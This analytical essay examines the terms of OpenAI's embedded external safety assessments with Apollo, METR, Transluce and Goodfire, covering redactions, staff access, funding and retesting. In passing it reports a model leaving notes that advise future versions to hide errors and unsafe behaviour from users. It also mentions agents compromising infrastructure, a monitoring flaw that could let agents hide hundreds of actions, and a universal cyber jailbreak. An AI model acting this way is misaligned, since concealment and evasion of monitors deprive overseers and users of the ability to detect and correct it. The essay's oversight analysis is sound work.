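| Object tested | Whether models covertly undermine their own or their successors' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Model internals during training runs |
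| Access | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; chain of thought; selected tests and transcripts | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Duration | Six people for four months | Short pilot | Six weeks from early December | Short pilot |
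| Choice of questions | Four agreed claims, for specific models and periods | Its own priorities within the selected run | Selected tests, plus some of its own | Monitoring, debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Staff contact | Employees OpenAI has authorized; Apollo can suggest others | Discussions with researchers and engineers, as the assessment requires | Researchers who can provide context | Discussions with researchers and engineers, as the assessment requires |
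| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Its own report, subject to redaction; nothing on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses, after redaction |
| Return | Apollo calls the pilot a first step towards broader access | A broader test of monitoring, if both sides agree on its scope | About eight weeks intended for early 2027, details not final | OpenAI plans further embedded work in general |

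The four projects mainly concern what happens inside OpenAI. METR and Goodfire will study training runs. Apollo will examine some released models as well as unreleased ones, but its questions are about training, evaluations and internal use. Transluce will also see both kinds but can publish results only for the released ones.

None of the four projects will mainly attack the safeguards of a deployed product. If OpenAI had built the email assistant, its users would learn little from these projects about whether the repaired filter works. Results from internal agents don't transfer directly to products either. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup.

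There are still good reasons to study internal models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester who saw only the finished product could easily miss this.

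The agreements still fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

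Whether an assessor needs the same access as an employee depends on what she wants to find out. Transluce can judge many of OpenAI's alignment tests by examining the tests, their results and the models. To determine whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, an assessor would need to know what staff did when a rule was inconvenient, and internal messages could be the best record of that. thezvi observed that none of the four projects covers this question.

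### Protecting secrets without hiding failures

Developers have a strong case for some confidentiality, because embedded assessors may see training code and methods that a competitor would find valuable. Reuters reported that the companies feared assessors would take this knowledge to rivals. The companies were discussing having employees observe the assessors at work and barring assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

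Secure computers can't stop an assessor from remembering what she has read, so a ban on working for several developers at once adds protection. But the ban should apply to individuals rather than whole organizations. An organization-wide ban would have prevented METR from assessing four companies' agents in 2026 and made it harder to compare developers by the same method.

Having employees observe the assessors is harder to justify. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. Escorts are reasonable in a building that holds confidential material, but the devices already make copying difficult. A constant observer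 would do little to stop an assessor from remembering what she saw, and would show the developer which failures she was investigating.

Testers also need to keep their questions secret, since a developer can train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute, and quotes Google DeepMind staff: "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This method can protect both sides when the test is a fixed set of questions, but it would be much less useful to an assessor who needs to read a developer's training records and decide what to look at next.

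The next problem is deciding what a developer may redact. Suppose an embedded assessor at the email assistant's developer learns that the filter was off for nine days in May because it had blocked too many harmless messages. She also learns the exact score at which the filter blocks a message. The developer should be able to remove the score from her report because it could help an attacker. Disclosing the outage would mainly embarrass the developer, and users whose messages went unprotected have good reason to know about it.

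To draw this distinction, Apollo's agreement rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. But the same sentence can contain both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Someone other than the developer's managers therefore needs to see the original text.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over redactions to the committee. The committee could check whether a removed passage contained a secret, but an outside arbitrator would be more convincing because the committee is part of the organization under review.

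The rules for the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring were much stricter. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the testers could not independently disclose that it had done so. Publishing only a short summary made sense while attackers might still exploit the flaws, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. But the ban on disclosing redactions adds almost no protection beyond the redactions themselves.

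Removing findings can seriously mislead readers. Suppose 100 assessments produce 20 serious findings and 80 clean results, and developers remove half of the serious findings. Readers then see 10 problems among 90 results, a rate of 11% instead of 20%. If the assessors can say that ten results are missing, readers at least know that the true rate might be higher. METR and Redwood expected greater transparency in later evaluations, and Apollo and Transluce have since obtained the right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

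Transluce accepted another broad restriction that prevents it from publishing results about internal-only models. An unreleased model's abilities can reveal a developer's commercial plans, so some delay is reasonable. Lifting the restriction when the model is released, or after a fixed period if the developer abandons it, would still protect those plans. The current restriction could permanently hide results about a model that a developer decides is too dangerous to release.

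Security is a separate reason for developers to control external testing. The summer incidents at UK AISI and Irregular justify isolation, monitoring and approval of internet access, but not control over an assessor's conclusions. They are of little relevance to someone who reads old transcripts on a company laptop.

### Staff time and unfinished findings

Every assessor needs engineers to supply records and answer questions, so developers have to limit the work. OpenAI restricted METR's first assessment to one training run and acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

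OpenAI deserves credit for choosing its largest reinforcement learning run to date, because a developer that wanted to avoid bad news could have offered a small, old model. METR can set its own priorities within the run and adjust its experiments as it learns. It can also look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors missed.

Even so, restricting what assessors may investigate is a poor way to save staff time. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to future versions. An assessor who found such notes in one run would want to know whether the next model had read them and followed the advice, and that evidence would be in a different run. If she has to negotiate for access to it, the developer can stop the investigation just as it becomes most interesting.

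OpenAI could instead offer METR fixed amounts of engineers' time and computing power, and let METR decide how to use them. If METR used half its allowance on an unexpected lead, it would have less left for its original questions, but OpenAI would not have to provide more. Some material would still need separate approval for security reasons.

Developers also worry that outsiders will publish findings that are wrong or already out of date. Even careful findings can be out of date by the time they are published. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked. A reader of their October summary could have mistaken an old weakness for a current one.

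The testers can mostly solve this by dating their findings and giving the developer a fixed time to correct errors. If the developer still disagrees, it can publish a reply. Anthropic's right to approve reports from new evaluators goes much further, because it lets the company block an accurate report. A new firm may well misunderstand a complicated system, but comments and corrections would deal with that.

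Anthropic and METR reached a compromise when METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 for its ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement and stated that the summary did not assess the model's alignment. Readers could therefore take Anthropic's influence into account and avoid treating the summary as a general verdict on safety.

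Developers have financial and legal reasons to want more control than this. Reuters noted that both companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings. Around the time of the November agreements, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". An assessor's report could become evidence in such a case. A company therefore has good reason to check the facts closely, but its judgement about which unfavourable passages are "confidential" also becomes less trustworthy.

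### Talking to employees

The rules on staff contact are among the most restrictive in Apollo's agreement. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can discuss confidential subjects with, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If another employee approaches an assessor, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that formal conversations must be on record.

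A list of contacts saves time and reduces the risk that someone will reveal an unrelated secret. It also lets the developer leave out the people most likely to know about a problem. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their own blind spots. An assessor who doesn't know that the email filter was off in May won't think to suggest the engineer who switched it off as a contact.

A narrower rule would let any employee discuss the agreed safety questions, with a reminder of which subjects remain off limits. The developer could still review the report for secrets. Employees would also need a way to speak without their managers learning their names, since they are unlikely to voice criticism in a recorded conversation.

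Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo also can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some check is sensible because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But if Apollo can't see the only record that supports an accurate claim, OpenAI can keep that claim out of the report by declining to confirm it.

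Apollo can then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. This protection is useful, but readers would still not know what was left out. It would be better to let Apollo publish the claim as unconfirmed, with OpenAI's denial beside it, as long as the claim contained no trade secret and did not identify the employee.

These questions have become more sensitive because OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that the employees had shared information inappropriately in connection with an outside safety collaboration.

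The three former employees question OpenAI's commitment to outside scrutiny. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni described watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He had asked colleagues why they had to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment. All three say the structure of the new assessments makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

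The employees may have broken a legitimate confidentiality rule and still be right that the assessors' access is too narrow. Their criticism of the agreements is easier to check than the reason for their dismissal, because the published terms support much of it. thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but warns that they could discourage other employees from helping outsiders. Clear written permission to answer assessors' questions would make that less likely without letting staff share whatever they liked.

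### Coming back to check

A single embedded stay, like any other single round of testing, ends before the assessor can see whether her findings changed anything. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities they found that affected its production safeguards, but the testers reported that they had not verified the fixes.

UK AISI had a similar problem with GPT-5.5 shortly before its public release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had addressed the jailbreak, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But UK AISI could not properly test that version.

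Transformer's conclusion that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked slightly understates the evidence, because outsiders took part in OpenAI's campaigns. But OpenAI organized those campaigns and reported the result, and the team that had broken the safeguards was probably best placed to try again. A developer may have good reason not to delay a release for weeks, but retesting one jailbreak could take a few days, and the institute could have continued testing after launch.

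None of the November agreements gives an assessor a firm right to such a retest. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. METR's second project would cover monitoring, which is close to what it tested in the summer, but it and OpenAI still have to agree on the scope. OpenAI can decline either project after seeing the first results.

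A narrower commitment would place little burden on the developer. The developer could promise one short retest of each serious finding within, say, 90 days of announcing a repair, and leave larger follow-up projects open to negotiation. The assessor could then count on checking the repair even if her first report was unwelcome, and the developer could estimate how much staff time to reserve.

### Who pays, and who can refuse

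External testers agree more about independence than about how to fund it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR worked without pay on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

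In the open letter, evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical for people to trust evaluators' reports.

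A fee for an assessment is less worrying than a larger business relationship. If the developer pays the whole fee in advance, the assessor loses nothing from that contract by reporting a serious failure. But a consulting firm that earns much more by helping customers use the developer's models still has a reason to avoid offending the developer. The risk is greater if the developer can also approve the report, as Anthropic says it can with new evaluators.

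Goodfire's position is also unusual because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. The newsletter also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence. But a project designed to help a developer improve its training can be very useful without giving the public an independent assessment of the result.

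A developer can still influence assessors who refuse payment. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each embedded staff member, for extra access and for the details of the follow-up. An unpaid assessor who wants to return next year may therefore hesitate to issue a harsh report, much as a paid one might.

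A fund that collected money from several developers and assigned the assessors would weaken both kinds of dependence. No single developer could reward a favourable report with another contract, and smaller testing groups could afford to take part. The fund would still need a way to make developers give access to the assessors it chose. Until then, advance payment and a guaranteed retest would help, because the developer could not withdraw either after an unfavourable report.

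Evaluators also differ over whether to accept limited access. Transluce decided a narrow pilot was worth doing and published its conditions beforehand. It will report which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined. Critics such as Von Arx worry that the public will think the assessors can see much more than they can. Both positions are reasonable, and disclosing the limits plainly helps reconcile them, provided the developer's announcements describe the access just as plainly.

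### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI in December

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about what they had agreed to. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training" (reinforcement learning).

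Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to provide. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were under way.

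Meinke and Chen may both be describing the same offer accurately. One very large training run can contain more material than six people could read in four months and still cover only a small part of Apollo's assignment. The transcripts could help Apollo judge whether that run rewarded subversion, but Apollo could not tell from them alone whether other models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, which is another of the four claims.

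OpenAI could reasonably start with one run, since the announcement divides Apollo's assessment into two stages. Keeping to that run for the whole four months would be much harder to defend. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, as Infobae notes, so outsiders can't yet tell whether Apollo is facing a firm limit or a slow negotiation.

Chen's complaint about timing has some merit, because public pressure can make a private compromise harder. But the pilot lasts only four months, and if Apollo had waited until its final report to object, it would have had no time to use any additional access. A written deadline for answering requests, perhaps five business days, would give OpenAI time to consider security and give Apollo less reason to argue in public.

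Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would not show that OpenAI's models are dangerous, and OpenAI could not fairly present it as a sign that they are safe. Its value would depend on how precisely Apollo could name the records it requested but did not receive, because the next assessor could then require access to them before starting work.
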